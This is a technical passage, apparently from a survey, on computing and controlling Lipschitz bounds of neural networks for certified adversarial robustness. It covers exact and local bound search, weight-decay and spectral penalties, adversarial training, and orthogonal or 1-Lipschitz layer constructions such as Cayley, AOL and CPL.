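In the example, W₂W₁ is 3 − 1 = 2, and the bound is 1 + 2.24 = 3.24. Applying the best diagonal rescaling first lowers it to 1 + 2 = 3, which matches LipSDP's bound but doesn't require a semidefinite solver. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several other bounds computed directly from the weights, using ReLU networks built to approximate x². In one construction, one bound grows linearly with depth and all the others grow exponentially.

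The slope limits also leave out much of what is known about ReLU, such as the fact that its output is never negative. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints For Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) derived every quadratic inequality that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. Their description for n units involves 2ⁿ conditions, so using all of them requires exponential computation, which LipSDP avoids.

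### Exact search

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the set of active units is fixed and the network acts like a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of any of these matrices. *ExLipBaB* (2026) finds it for ReLU networks and others made of flat pieces with branch and bound, a search that discards most regions without visiting them:

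1. Compute an upper bound on the slope over the whole set of inputs.
2. Take the part of that set with the largest upper bound and split it, for example by whether a certain unit is on or off.
3. Compute an upper bound for each new part, and record the steepest slope found so far.
4. Repeat until no part has an upper bound above the steepest slope found.

In the one-input network with c = 0, splitting on the first unit is enough to determine the slope in each case. If the first unit is off, x is negative, so the second unit is off too and the slope is 0. If it is on, x is positive, so the second unit is on too and the slope is 2. The search can also stop early, because the largest remaining upper bound is valid at every stage.

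Integer programming performs a similar search by giving each unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) adds constraints that describe the activation regions at each layer. These constraints exclude combinations of active units that no input can produce.

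All these searches take exponential time in the worst case. Avant and Morgansen wrote in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) that exact integer programming worked only for very small networks, and only when distance was measured as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences or as the largest of them. Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler (October 2026) combine the two approaches. Kuang and colleagues say this method runs semidefinite programming inside an exponential-time algorithm to reduce the looseness caused by biases and by units that never switch on.

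### Local bounds

A certificate for one image only needs a bound that holds near that image. Many units cannot switch on there, and a unit that stays off transmits no change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, a 2021 paper, use this as follows:

1. Choose a distance R and compute, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit on every unit's input over all images within R.
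2. If a unit's upper limit is zero or less, delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it.
3. Multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices.

Deleting a row or column never raises a spectral norm, so the local bound is never larger than the product. In the example with c = 1, the second unit is off near x = 0.5. Only the weights 3 and 1 remain, so the bound falls from 4.47 to 3. Near x = −0.5 both units are off, so the bound is 0.

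Avant and Morgansen also tighten the bound for units that start well below zero but can switch on. Suppose a ReLU's input is −3 at the original image and can reach at most 1. When the input has risen by 4, the output has risen by only 1, so the unit passes on at most a quarter of the change. This smaller factor is valid because a certificate compares each altered image with the original.

The bound grows with R, because more units can switch on in a larger neighbourhood. Avant and Morgansen therefore increase R as long as R times the bound stays below the margin divided by √2. Their bounds were far below the global product for small R but approached it as R grew. On one graphics processor, each bound took 0.1 seconds for their MNIST network, 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16. With VGG-16, computing one bound for each of the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test set would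 take almost five years.

Interval limits can also tighten a semidefinite bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* propagates the input limits through the network and uses the results to narrow each unit's slope range. A ReLU's slope is exactly 1 if the unit must stay on and exactly 0 if it must stay off.

Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to train networks with the local bound. They gave each ReLU a learned ceiling, above which its output is constant, and added a penalty that pushes each ReLU's input below zero or above its ceiling. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional and two dense layers, at a radius of 0.141. BCP is an earlier training method that uses the global product.

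| Training and bound | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| BCP, with the local bound applied afterwards | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.8% |
| Training with the local bound | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

The local bound requires a separate power iteration for each image because different images switch off different units. During training, Huang and colleagues store the vectors for every image and reuse them as starting points. When they instead ran only two rounds from a fresh random vector each time, training relied on norm estimates that were too low, and certified robust accuracy fell to 0.5%, although accuracy under attack was 69.0%. At test time, they compute the local bound only for the 13.8% of images that the global bound fails to certify and an attack fails to break.

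### Why ordinary networks still get no useful certificates

No valid bound can certify a radius longer than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The attack on Huang and colleagues' ordinary network succeeded within a distance of 0.141 on so many images that no valid bound could certify more than 32.5% of all the images tested at that radius.

For images without a nearby adversarial example, the bound is still far too loose. To certify a radius of 0.141 with a margin of 10, AlexNet's product would have to fall by a factor of more than 700,000, and Greedy SeqLip lowered it by a factor of less than 7. The methods that tighten the bound most are too slow for networks of that size. Even the exact global constant may be too large, because it depends on the steepest point among all possible inputs. Local bounds avoid that problem, but they work poorly on ordinary networks. Huang and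 colleagues found that far more units could vary near an image in their ordinary network than in the networks trained for certification, so there were fewer rows and columns to delete.

A tighter bound improves less on the product of the layer norms when the network was trained to keep that product small. Applying the local bound to the finished BCP network certified only another 0.5% of the images, whereas training with it certified another 3% and raised ordinary accuracy by five percentage points. Training with the bound helps more because the weights can change so that the units responsible for the largest amplification stay constant near each image, while after training the method can only delete units that are already constant.

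## What weight regularisation does to the bound

Many networks are already trained with a penalty on large weights, usually weight decay. This penalty limits the product of the layer norms, but certified radii grow only if the product falls faster than the logit margins. Other penalties act on each layer's norm, on all of its singular values, or on the product of the norms.

### The limit that weight decay sets

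Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. For a matrix W, this sum is the squared Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F². The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ never exceeds ‖W‖_F, so for K layers, the product of the squared spectral norms is at most the product of the squared Frobenius norms.

The geometric mean of several positive numbers never exceeds their arithmetic mean. The product of K squared Frobenius norms is therefore at most their average raised to the power K. Taking the square root gives

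∏‖W‖₂ ≤ (Σ‖W‖_F² / K)^(K/2).

Weight decay penalises the sum on the right. Halving that sum in a 50-layer network lowers the limit by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

In the worked example with two inputs, the squared weights add up to 5 in the first layer and 4 in the second. Their average is 4.5, and with K = 2 the exponent is 1, so the limit is 4.5. The actual product is 2.83.

The two sides are equal only if every matrix has a single nonzero singular value and all the matrices have the same norm. Otherwise, the limit can be extremely loose. For example, if ten layers are each the 100×100 identity matrix, the product of their spectral norms is 1. Each matrix has a squared Frobenius norm of 100, so the limit is 100⁵, or ten billion.

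This inequality guarantees a product of at most 1 only if the average squared Frobenius norm is at most 1. A 100×100 layer has 10,000 weights, so their typical size could be no more than 0.01. A random matrix with weights of that size has a spectral norm of about 0.2, and the product of ten such norms is about 10⁻⁷. The weights must therefore be far smaller to satisfy the inequality's condition than to keep the product itself at most 1.

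### Scale and balance

If weight decay did nothing but shrink all layers equally, it would not change the certified radii of a ReLU network without biases, because the margin and the product of the layer norms would fall by the same factor. It would only make the network's probabilities less extreme.

Batch normalisation can cancel the shrinkage. If the weights of a convolution fall to a tenth of their size, the standard deviation of its outputs does too. Batch normalisation then divides by this standard deviation, which restores the original scale, apart from the effect of the small constant in its denominator. The norm of the two operations together is therefore almost unchanged, even though the norm of the convolution is ten times smaller.

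Weight decay does help by evening out the scales of hidden units. Rescaling one hidden unit of the worked example by 100, which raised the product from 2.83 to 141, also raises the sum of squared weights from 9 to about 10,006, so weight decay strongly opposes it. In general, if the weights into a unit have length a and the weights out of it have length b, rescaling by c gives a sum of

c²a² + b²/c².

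This is smallest when the two terms are equal. Making them equal for both hidden units lowers the sum to 8.49 and brings the product back to 2.83.

The inequality also gives a lower limit on the certified radius:

certified radius ≥ logit margin / (√2 × (Σ‖W‖_F² / K)^(K/2)).

The classification loss pushes the margin up and weight decay pushes the sum of squares down, so together they favour weights that make the right-hand side large. This connects weight decay to certification, but only weakly. For the ten identity layers, the right-hand side is ten billion times smaller than the certified radius.

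### Penalties and the shape of the singular values

The 100×100 identity matrix and a 100×100 rank-one matrix with norm 1 both contribute a factor of 1 to the product. The identity preserves every difference between two inputs. The rank-one matrix has 99 singular values of zero, so it reduces each input to a single number. It shrinks a difference in a random direction to about a tenth of its length.

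A single number may be enough to separate two classes, but ten classes of images placed along one line lie close together, so the margins tend to be small compared with the product of the layers' norms. A useful certificate needs layers that have small norms and still preserve the differences between classes.

The common methods treat these two matrices differently. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, which shrinks all singular values by the same factor. Weight decay penalises the identity a hundred times as heavily as the rank-one matrix.

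Yoshida and Miyato's spectral penalty instead depends only on the largest singular value of each layer. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write it as

(λ/2) × Σ‖W‖₂²,

where λ sets the strength. Its gradient for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where σ is the largest singular value, v is the direction that the layer stretches most, and u is the direction of the result. Each step therefore reduces the largest singular value and leaves the others alone until one of them becomes the largest. A single round of power iteration per update is usually enough to estimate u and v.

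Unlike a penalty, a projection resets the weights after an update if their norm exceeds a chosen limit. The simplest version divides the whole matrix by the ratio of its norm to the limit, which shrinks all the singular values. Singular value clipping, which Sedghi and colleagues proposed for convolutions, reduces only those above the limit. For a convolution, clipping is done separately at each frequency, and converting the result back usually gives a kernel as large as the image. Cutting that kernel down to its original size changes the singular values again, so the norm has to be checked again.

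Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced, use the orthogonality penalty

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where I is the identity and β sets the strength. A square matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on has a penalty of β/2 times the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)². The penalty therefore lowers singular values above 1 and raises those between 0 and 1.

In the table, λ, β and the norm limit are all 1. The last column shows what singular values of 3, 1 and 0.2 become under each method, without the classification loss, when the largest reaches 1. For orthogonality, it shows their final values.

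| Method | Penalty on the identity | Penalty on the rank-one matrix | Singular values 3, 1, 0.2 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, ½‖W‖_F² | 50 | 0.5 | 1, 0.33, 0.07 |
| Spectral penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| Projection by division | none | none | 1, 0.33, 0.07 |
| Projection by clipping | none | none | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0 | 49.5 | 1, 1, 1 |

The slope of the orthogonality penalty with respect to a singular value σ is 2βσ(σ² − 1), which is zero at σ = 0. So although the exact rank-one matrix has a large penalty, the penalty's gradient does nothing to raise its 99 zero singular values.

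Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty alone, with both β and the step size equal to ½, is the same as a classical method for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces every singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. A value starting at 3 would grow in magnitude without limit, so the method first rescales the matrix to have norm at most 1.

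During training, the classification loss counteracts the penalty, so the singular values end up only near 1. Suppose the classification loss pushes a layer's largest singular value upwards with a slope of 0.1. With β = 1, the penalty balances this push when the singular value is about 1.024. Over fifty such layers, the product of the largest singular values is about 3.3, so assuming a product of 1 would make the certified radii more than three times too large. After training with any penalty, one must still compute an upper bound on each layer's norm, which is unnecessary for constructions that fix the norm exactly.

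### Weight decay in linear classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, then searched for the smallest changes that would make each classifier misclassify all the training images. They measured the size of each change as its root mean square over the pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying this value by √784 = 28 gives the Euclidean distance.

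| Strength of weight decay | Test error | Mean change per pixel | Mean Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻² | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

With stronger weight decay, a larger change to the input was needed to alter the classifiers' predictions. The first increase in weight decay raised the required change by about 60% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The second raised it by another 40% and lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

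These distances are more informative than most attack results because, as Szegedy and colleagues note, their search would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, as it is for a linear classifier. The pairwise certified radius of a linear classifier also equals the true distance to the boundary, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. The experiment therefore suggests that weight decay raised the margins relative to the weights.

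Weight decay had changed the directions of the weight vectors, since a change of scale alone cannot explain this. If stronger decay had only shrunk all the weights and biases in proportion, the three classifiers would have had identical boundaries, and the same altered images would have fooled all of them. But images altered to fool the classifier with the weakest decay raised the error of the one with the strongest decay from 21.2% on the unaltered training images to just 22.7%.

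If the digits are equally common, then in the limit of extremely strong weight decay, the weights for each digit become proportional to the average image of that digit minus the average of all images. Such a classifier compares broad shapes. It can't use faint patterns that would help separate difficult digits, because those patterns need large weights. This is consistent with both the higher error and the longer distances.

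The result doesn't apply directly to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues also tested two networks with two hidden layers each, but with only one setting of weight decay. These networks had test errors of about 1.6%, and changes of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel were enough to make them misclassify images. They were far more accurate than the linear classifiers, but about as vulnerable to such changes as the linear classifier with the weakest decay.

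### Margins divided by the product

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, studied how the product of the layers' spectral norms and the margins change together. They wanted to explain why networks that can fit any labels still perform well on new data. They trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, without normalisation layers or weight decay, and tracked this product.

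The product kept growing during training, even after the gap between test error and training error had levelled off. The margins grew faster, so the product divided by the margin declined. The network's certified radii would therefore have tended to increase, although the product alone would suggest that the network was becoming less stable.

They also trained the network on randomly assigned labels, which it could fit only by memorising each image. The raw margins at the end of training were similar for true and random labels, but after normalisation they were clearly smaller for the random labels.

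Their normalisation differs slightly from the one in a certificate. They divided each margin by the spectral complexity, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms multiplied by a correction factor, and by a term for the size of the data. For AlexNet, the correction factor depends on the ratio of another norm of each layer to its spectral norm. Scaling a layer down leaves this ratio unchanged, but lowering its rank can reduce it. The ratio is 100 for the 100×100 identity matrix and at most 10 for a rank-one matrix of the same size. Their measure therefore favours low-rank layers, as weight decay does, whereas a certificate uses only the spectral norm of each layer.

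In a separate comparison, Bartlett and colleagues trained the network with several strengths of weight decay, and the distributions of normalised margins did not visibly improve. The certified radii could still have changed if the correction factor had changed, but the result is not evidence that ordinary weight decay increases them in a deep network. Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a penalty that does improve these margins.

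The product of a network's layer norms is the same for every image, so ranking images by margin also ranks them by the certified radius from the formula with √2. When Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the predicted class changed for 5.86% of the 100 images with the smallest margins, but for only 0.04% of images with large margins. The ranking was therefore somewhat informative about stability, although random noise is a weak test.

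### Smaller norms did not stop attacks

Liang and Huang tested whether penalising layer norms makes networks harder to fool. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, singular value clipping and a new method, norm decay, which penalises either the largest column sum or the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer. They left out Parseval networks and a method by Gouk and colleagues because these may not control the true norm of a convolution.

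AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, reduced the accuracy of all the regularised networks to close to zero when it could change each colour value by up to 4/255 or 8/255. The table therefore shows accuracy under a weaker attack, limited to changes of 1/255, for the strongest setting of each method.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipping | Column-sum penalty | Row-sum penalty |
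|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

All 16 regularised networks did worse than the corresponding network without a penalty. On unaltered images, the strongest weight decay raised the accuracy of all four networks by one to two percentage points. Milder settings gave mixed results under attack. For example, clipping the singular values of ResNet-18 at 1.5 raised its accuracy under attack from 37.0% to 43.2%.

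Liang and Huang then trained the same four kinds of network with three forms of adversarial training. These networks were much harder to fool, but the norms of their layers were at least as large as those of ordinary networks. The increase was greatest in ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

To explain these results, they break the usual reasoning into steps. Large layer norms are supposed to give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which in turn is supposed to make its local constants large near the data. The outputs then change sharply near an image, so a small change to the image can alter its predicted class.

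They argue that the first two steps can fail. Large layer norms need not produce a large global constant, because layers can partly or completely cancel each other's effects. A large global constant also need not produce large local constants near the data, because the network may be steep only away from the data. If images of different classes are more than twice the attack distance apart, a network with an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant can still classify every image correctly under every permitted attack.

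A classifier with one input illustrates the second point. Suppose one class has inputs at or below 0 and the other has inputs at or above 1. The logit gap is −1 up to x = 0.499, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.501 and stays there. The slope between those points is 1,000, but every input in the data is at least 0.5 from the boundary.

They suggest that accuracy under attack is lower because a norm penalty restricts the weights the network can use. To stay accurate on the training images, the network may have to give up some flatness around them. They do not test this explanation separately.

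None of this contradicts the certificate. In the one-input example, dividing the gap of 1 by the slope of 1,000 gives a certified radius of 0.001 at x = 0, which is a correct but very poor lower bound on the true distance of 0.5.

Liang and Huang measured accuracy under attack, not certified robust accuracy. They did not divide the margins by the products, so their results do not show whether the penalties lengthened or shortened the certified radii. They also compared norms only for the convolutional and dense layers. The standard versions of three of the four networks include batch normalisation, whose scaling factors can offset a change in the norm of a convolution.

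Liang and Huang also attacked a published network whose layers all have Euclidean norm one. Its accuracy under changes of up to 8/255 to each input value was 8.4%, compared with about 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. But such changes can be about twelve times as long as the standard certified radius for CIFAR-10. The test shows that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't protect against changes of that size, but not how well it protects against shorter ones.

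The experiments still show that adding weight decay or clipping singular values, without doing anything about the margins, is not a reliable way to make a network harder to fool. By contrast, BCP, which trains on the bound and the margin together, nearly doubled accuracy under attack in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

### Adversarial training as a local norm penalty

Adversarially trained networks can be robust despite their large layer norms because adversarial training acts on a different norm. Close to an image, a ReLU network behaves like a single matrix, the Jacobian J, whose entries are the slopes of the logits with respect to the input values. If no ReLU switches on or off within a distance ε of the image, a change δ of length at most ε moves the logits by exactly Jδ.

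The attack that moves the logits furthest therefore uses a change of length ε in the direction that J stretches most, which moves the logits by ε‖J‖₂. Training the network to reduce this movement is the same as penalising the spectral norm of J at each training image.

Roth and colleagues prove that the usual way of searching for an attack then becomes power iteration on J. Each round passes the current change forwards through the network and passes the result backwards to find a better direction. The equivalence is exact under three conditions:

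- The set of active ReLUs stays the same throughout the permitted neighbourhood.
- The attack takes very large steps, so each step goes straight to the edge of the neighbourhood.
- The attack tries to maximise the distance between the original and altered logits.

The last condition matters because the direction that moves the logits furthest may not help change the predicted class. In the worked example, the Jacobian at (1, 0.5) has rows (2, 1) and (2, −1). The direction it stretches most is (1, 0), which raises both logits equally and leaves the margin unchanged. An attack meant to change the class would reduce the second input instead. Adversarial training usually maximises the classification loss, which targets the class more directly, so the theorem describes a closely related method rather than the usual one.

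Roth and colleagues compared the training methods on CIFAR-10 using a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network. They adjusted the strength of each penalty until the network's accuracy on unaltered images matched that of an adversarially trained network. Penalising the norm of the Jacobian at the training images made networks about as hard to fool as adversarial training did. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' norms had little effect on robustness or on the singular values of the Jacobian at test images. Using ten rounds of power iteration per update instead of one made no difference.

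Their explanation is that a penalty on the layers' norms does not depend on where the data lie. A good classifier could be almost flat around each class and change steeply in the empty space between classes. The global constant depends on the steep parts, so a global penalty acts mostly where there are no images. Batch normalisation in their networks may also have undone part of the penalty's effect.

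They also measured how far an input can move before the set of active ReLUs changes. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both increased this distance around test images but had no effect on it at random points far from the data. This fits Liang and Huang's finding, since a method that flattens the network only near the data need not reduce the norms of its layers.

A Jacobian penalty provides no certificate, because it controls the slopes only at the training images. It also takes about as much computation as adversarial training, because power iteration has to run separately for each image.

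### Penalising the product itself

Kuang and colleagues set a target for the product and train the network to meet it. They minimise

classification loss + μ × product of the layer constants,

and update the multiplier μ every 200 steps by multiplying it by the current product divided by the target. If the product is twice the target, μ doubles. If the product falls below the target, μ shrinks and the classification loss gains influence.

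Penalising the product of the layers' norms differs from penalising each layer separately, because one layer can have a larger norm if the others have smaller ones. Training can also lower the product by removing stretches in one layer that the next layer undoes. Kuang and colleagues expect the product to become a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant under such a penalty, but they prove this only for networks without activation functions.

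They combined the penalty with a new activation function that replaces each number y with the pair cos y and sin y. The slopes of this pair are −sin y and cos y, and their squares always add up to 1. A small change in y therefore always moves the pair by the same distance, whereas a ReLU passes on either all of a change or none of it. The layer needs no biases inside the functions, because

sin(y + b) = cos b × sin y + sin b × cos y,

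so the next weight matrix can do the work of a bias b. The biases that made the product loose in earlier examples thus become weights, and the spectral norm takes them into account. Each unit also has a learned scale that does not affect the bound.

The experiment used MNIST networks with 100 units per hidden layer and ten target bounds from 10 to 100. Kuang and colleagues compared their method with four architectures that satisfy the bound by construction, including CPL and Sandwich. The table gives the average training loss for three of the targets.

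| Target bound | CPL | Sandwich | ReLU with the penalty | Cosine and sine with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 27.8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The method with cosine and sine had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest loss at the other three, which were the smallest. The ordinary ReLU network with the penalty had a lower loss than Sandwich at the three largest targets. Penalising the simple product can therefore compete with much more elaborate methods, at least on this measure.

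A low training loss is only indirect evidence of large certified radii. If an image's loss is small and nearly all of it comes from one rival class, the margin is about −ln(loss). At a target of 100, a loss of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a margin of 18.6 and a certified radius of about 0.131. Sandwich's loss was 2.5 times higher, which by the same calculation gives a radius of 0.125, about 5% smaller.

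The estimated radius is also larger at the small targets, where the losses are highest. At a target of 10, CPL's loss corresponds to a radius of about 0.57, compared with about 0.53 for the method with cosine and sine. These are rough estimates for a typical training image, since they use averages that hide variation between images. Kuang and colleagues report no certified robust accuracy. Test accuracy differed little across methods and targets, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79%.

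The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the final network meets its target. Kuang and colleagues averaged the loss only over training steps at which the product was low enough. One of their final networks had a product of 77.60, just above its target of 77.43. The certificate is still valid if it uses the computed product instead of the target.

### Optimisers and transformers

The optimiser determines how strictly weight decay limits a layer's norm. In plain gradient descent, the gradient can be arbitrarily large, so weight decay alone guarantees no limit. Weight decay does guarantee a limit with Muon, a recent optimiser used for language models, because Muon replaces the update for each weight matrix with one that has nearly the same singular directions but singular values close to 1. It computes this replacement by applying to the update an iteration similar to the one that Parseval networks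 apply to the weights.

If O is such an update, η the step size and λ the strength of weight decay, one training step gives

new W = (1 − ηλ)W − ηO.

Suppose O has norm at most 1 and ηλ is below 1. If W has norm at most 1/λ, the new norm is at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η, which equals 1/λ. The norm therefore never exceeds 1/λ if it starts below it. In practice the singular values of O are only approximately 1, so the limit is proportional to the largest one.

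This guarantee applies to every matrix that Muon trains, but it can be far too weak for certification. With λ = 0.1, each norm can reach 10, and the product of the norms over 12 consecutive layers can reach 10¹². Guaranteeing norms of at most 1 would require λ = 1, which would strongly restrict the weights.

Limiting the weights of a transformer is not enough to bound its Lipschitz constant, because the usual form of attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Shortcut connections also raise the bound. A transformer with 12 blocks usually has 24 residual branches, and if each branch has a constant of 1, the bound can reach 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

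Multiplying the output of each branch by 1/24 reduces that bound to (1 + 1/24)²⁴, or about 2.7. LipsFormer's weighted shortcuts allow this kind of reduction. But a smaller weight also limits how much each branch can contribute to the logits, so the certified radii grow only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor than the bound does.

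## Building norm-one layers and training them for large margins

A weight penalty encourages small norms but doesn't guarantee them, so one must still compute every layer's norm after training. Instead, one can design each layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any weights. The product bound is then at most 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2. It is still difficult to get large margins from such a network. Their size depends on how much of a change in its input each layer passes on, the training loss and the amount of data.

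### Why the layers should be orthogonal

Norm-one layers are useful because they keep the network's Lipschitz bound from growing with depth. The bound's exact value of 1 is chosen for convenience, since rescaling the logits leaves the certified radius unchanged.

Spectral normalisation can serve as such a constraint if the network divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm before using it. This sets the largest singular value to 1 but also shrinks the others. Suppose one normalised layer keeps the first coordinate and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each pair of layers shrinks every change in the input by a factor of 3, so ten layers shrink it by 3⁵, or 243. The product bound is still 1, which is 243 times the true constant, and the certified radii are too small by the same factor.

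The singular values of an orthogonal layer all equal 1. A product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of such layers preserves the length of every vector. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, the same as the product of the layers' norms. Only the activation functions between the layers can make that product a loose bound.

A looser constraint can still help in practice. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks that both reach about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One was trained with ordinary weight decay and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other was trained with the Muon optimiser and a cap on the singular values, and had a bound of 15.2. Attacks needed larger changes to fool the second network, but this result does not certify its robustness. The paper also measures lengths as root mean squares,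 so neither bound can be used directly in the Euclidean formula.

### The Cayley transform

Gradient descent changes each weight freely, and an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal under such changes. Most constructions therefore train an unrestricted matrix V and use a formula to turn it into an orthogonal one. The Cayley transform does this in two steps:

A = V − Vᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

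The first step makes A skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. For any vector u, Au is then perpendicular to u. By Pythagoras, (I + A)u and (I − A)u have the same squared length, ‖u‖² + ‖Au‖². Q maps (I + A)u to (I − A)u, so it preserves length. I + A is always invertible because it never shortens a vector.

For example, let V have 0.5 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Changing the 0.5 changes the angle, but Q remains a rotation.

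For a convolution with circular padding, Trockman and Kolter (2021) made the whole layer orthogonal by applying the Cayley transform to the small matrix at each frequency. Every training step therefore requires many matrix inversions. Prach, Brau and colleagues note in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that this computation grows with the size of the image and the cube of the number of channels. Once training ends, the program can store the finished matrices and skip the inversions.

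### AOL rescales the columns

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers require no matrix inversion. They divide each column i of an unrestricted matrix P by √sᵢ, where sᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP.

The result never has a norm above 1. Write gᵢⱼ for the entries of PᵀP. For any vector y, the squared length of Py is the sum of gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ over all i and j. Since |yᵢyⱼ| is at most (yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2, and PᵀP is symmetric,

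‖Py‖² ≤ s₁y₁² + s₂y₂² + …

Dividing column i by √sᵢ is the same as dividing the i-th input by √sᵢ before applying P. If the original input is x, then yᵢ = xᵢ/√sᵢ, and the right-hand side becomes ‖x‖².

If the columns of P are perpendicular, AOL makes the layer exactly orthogonal. For example, it turns the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) into the identity, whereas dividing the matrix by its spectral norm would leave singular values of 1 and 1/3. Otherwise, AOL may do no better than dividing by the spectral norm. In the earlier example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), both rows of PᵀP sum to 45, so AOL divides both columns by √45. This is the spectral norm, so the singular values become 1 and 1/3.

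Training can correct this by making the columns more nearly perpendicular. Hu and colleagues report that, in experiments, AOL layers and the residual layers described next become almost orthogonal by the end of training. For a convolution, AOL computes the sums directly from the kernel, so the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the image.

### Convex potential layers

The usual rule for a residual block gives a bound of 1 plus the constant of the branch, which is always too large here. Convex potential layers (CPL) keep the shortcut but arrange the branch so that it can only subtract from the change that passes through it:

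output = x − (2/‖W‖²) × Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

If S is the diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for the others, a small change u in the input changes the output by u − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀSWu. WᵀSW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². Multiplying by 2/‖W‖² puts them between 0 and 2, and subtracting them from 1 leaves values between −1 and 1, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

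With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The usual rule gives this layer a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but its slope is only ever 1 or −1.

The formula uses the norm of W, which CPL estimates by power iteration, a method that approaches the norm from below. An estimate that is 5% too low can raise the layer's Lipschitz constant to about 1.22, so a valid certificate requires an upper bound on the norm.

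### Other constructions

The table lists other layers, using descriptions by Prach and colleagues, Lai and colleagues and Brau and colleagues.

| Layer | Construction | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP | Builds a k×k kernel from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices | Orthogonalises each matrix by an iterative method |
| SOC | Takes the exponential of a skew-symmetric kernel | Adds up 5 terms in training and 12 in use, with a convolution for each |
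| LOT | Computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) at each frequency | Repeats an approximate square root ten times, which takes much memory |
| Cholesky | Orthogonalises a dense matrix by a standard factorisation | Suits dense layers |
| SLL | Replaces the norm in CPL with scaling factors like those of AOL | Avoids power iteration |
| Sandwich | Puts the activation between two matrices that meet the conditions of LipSDP | Bounds the whole layer, including its activation |
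| BRO | Computes I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Gives an orthogonal matrix without iteration |

SLL and Sandwich layers come from the semidefinite approach to bounding a trained network, in which a solver looks for multipliers that prove a bound for fixed weights. The formulas for these layers produce only weights for which such a proof exists, so training needs no solver.

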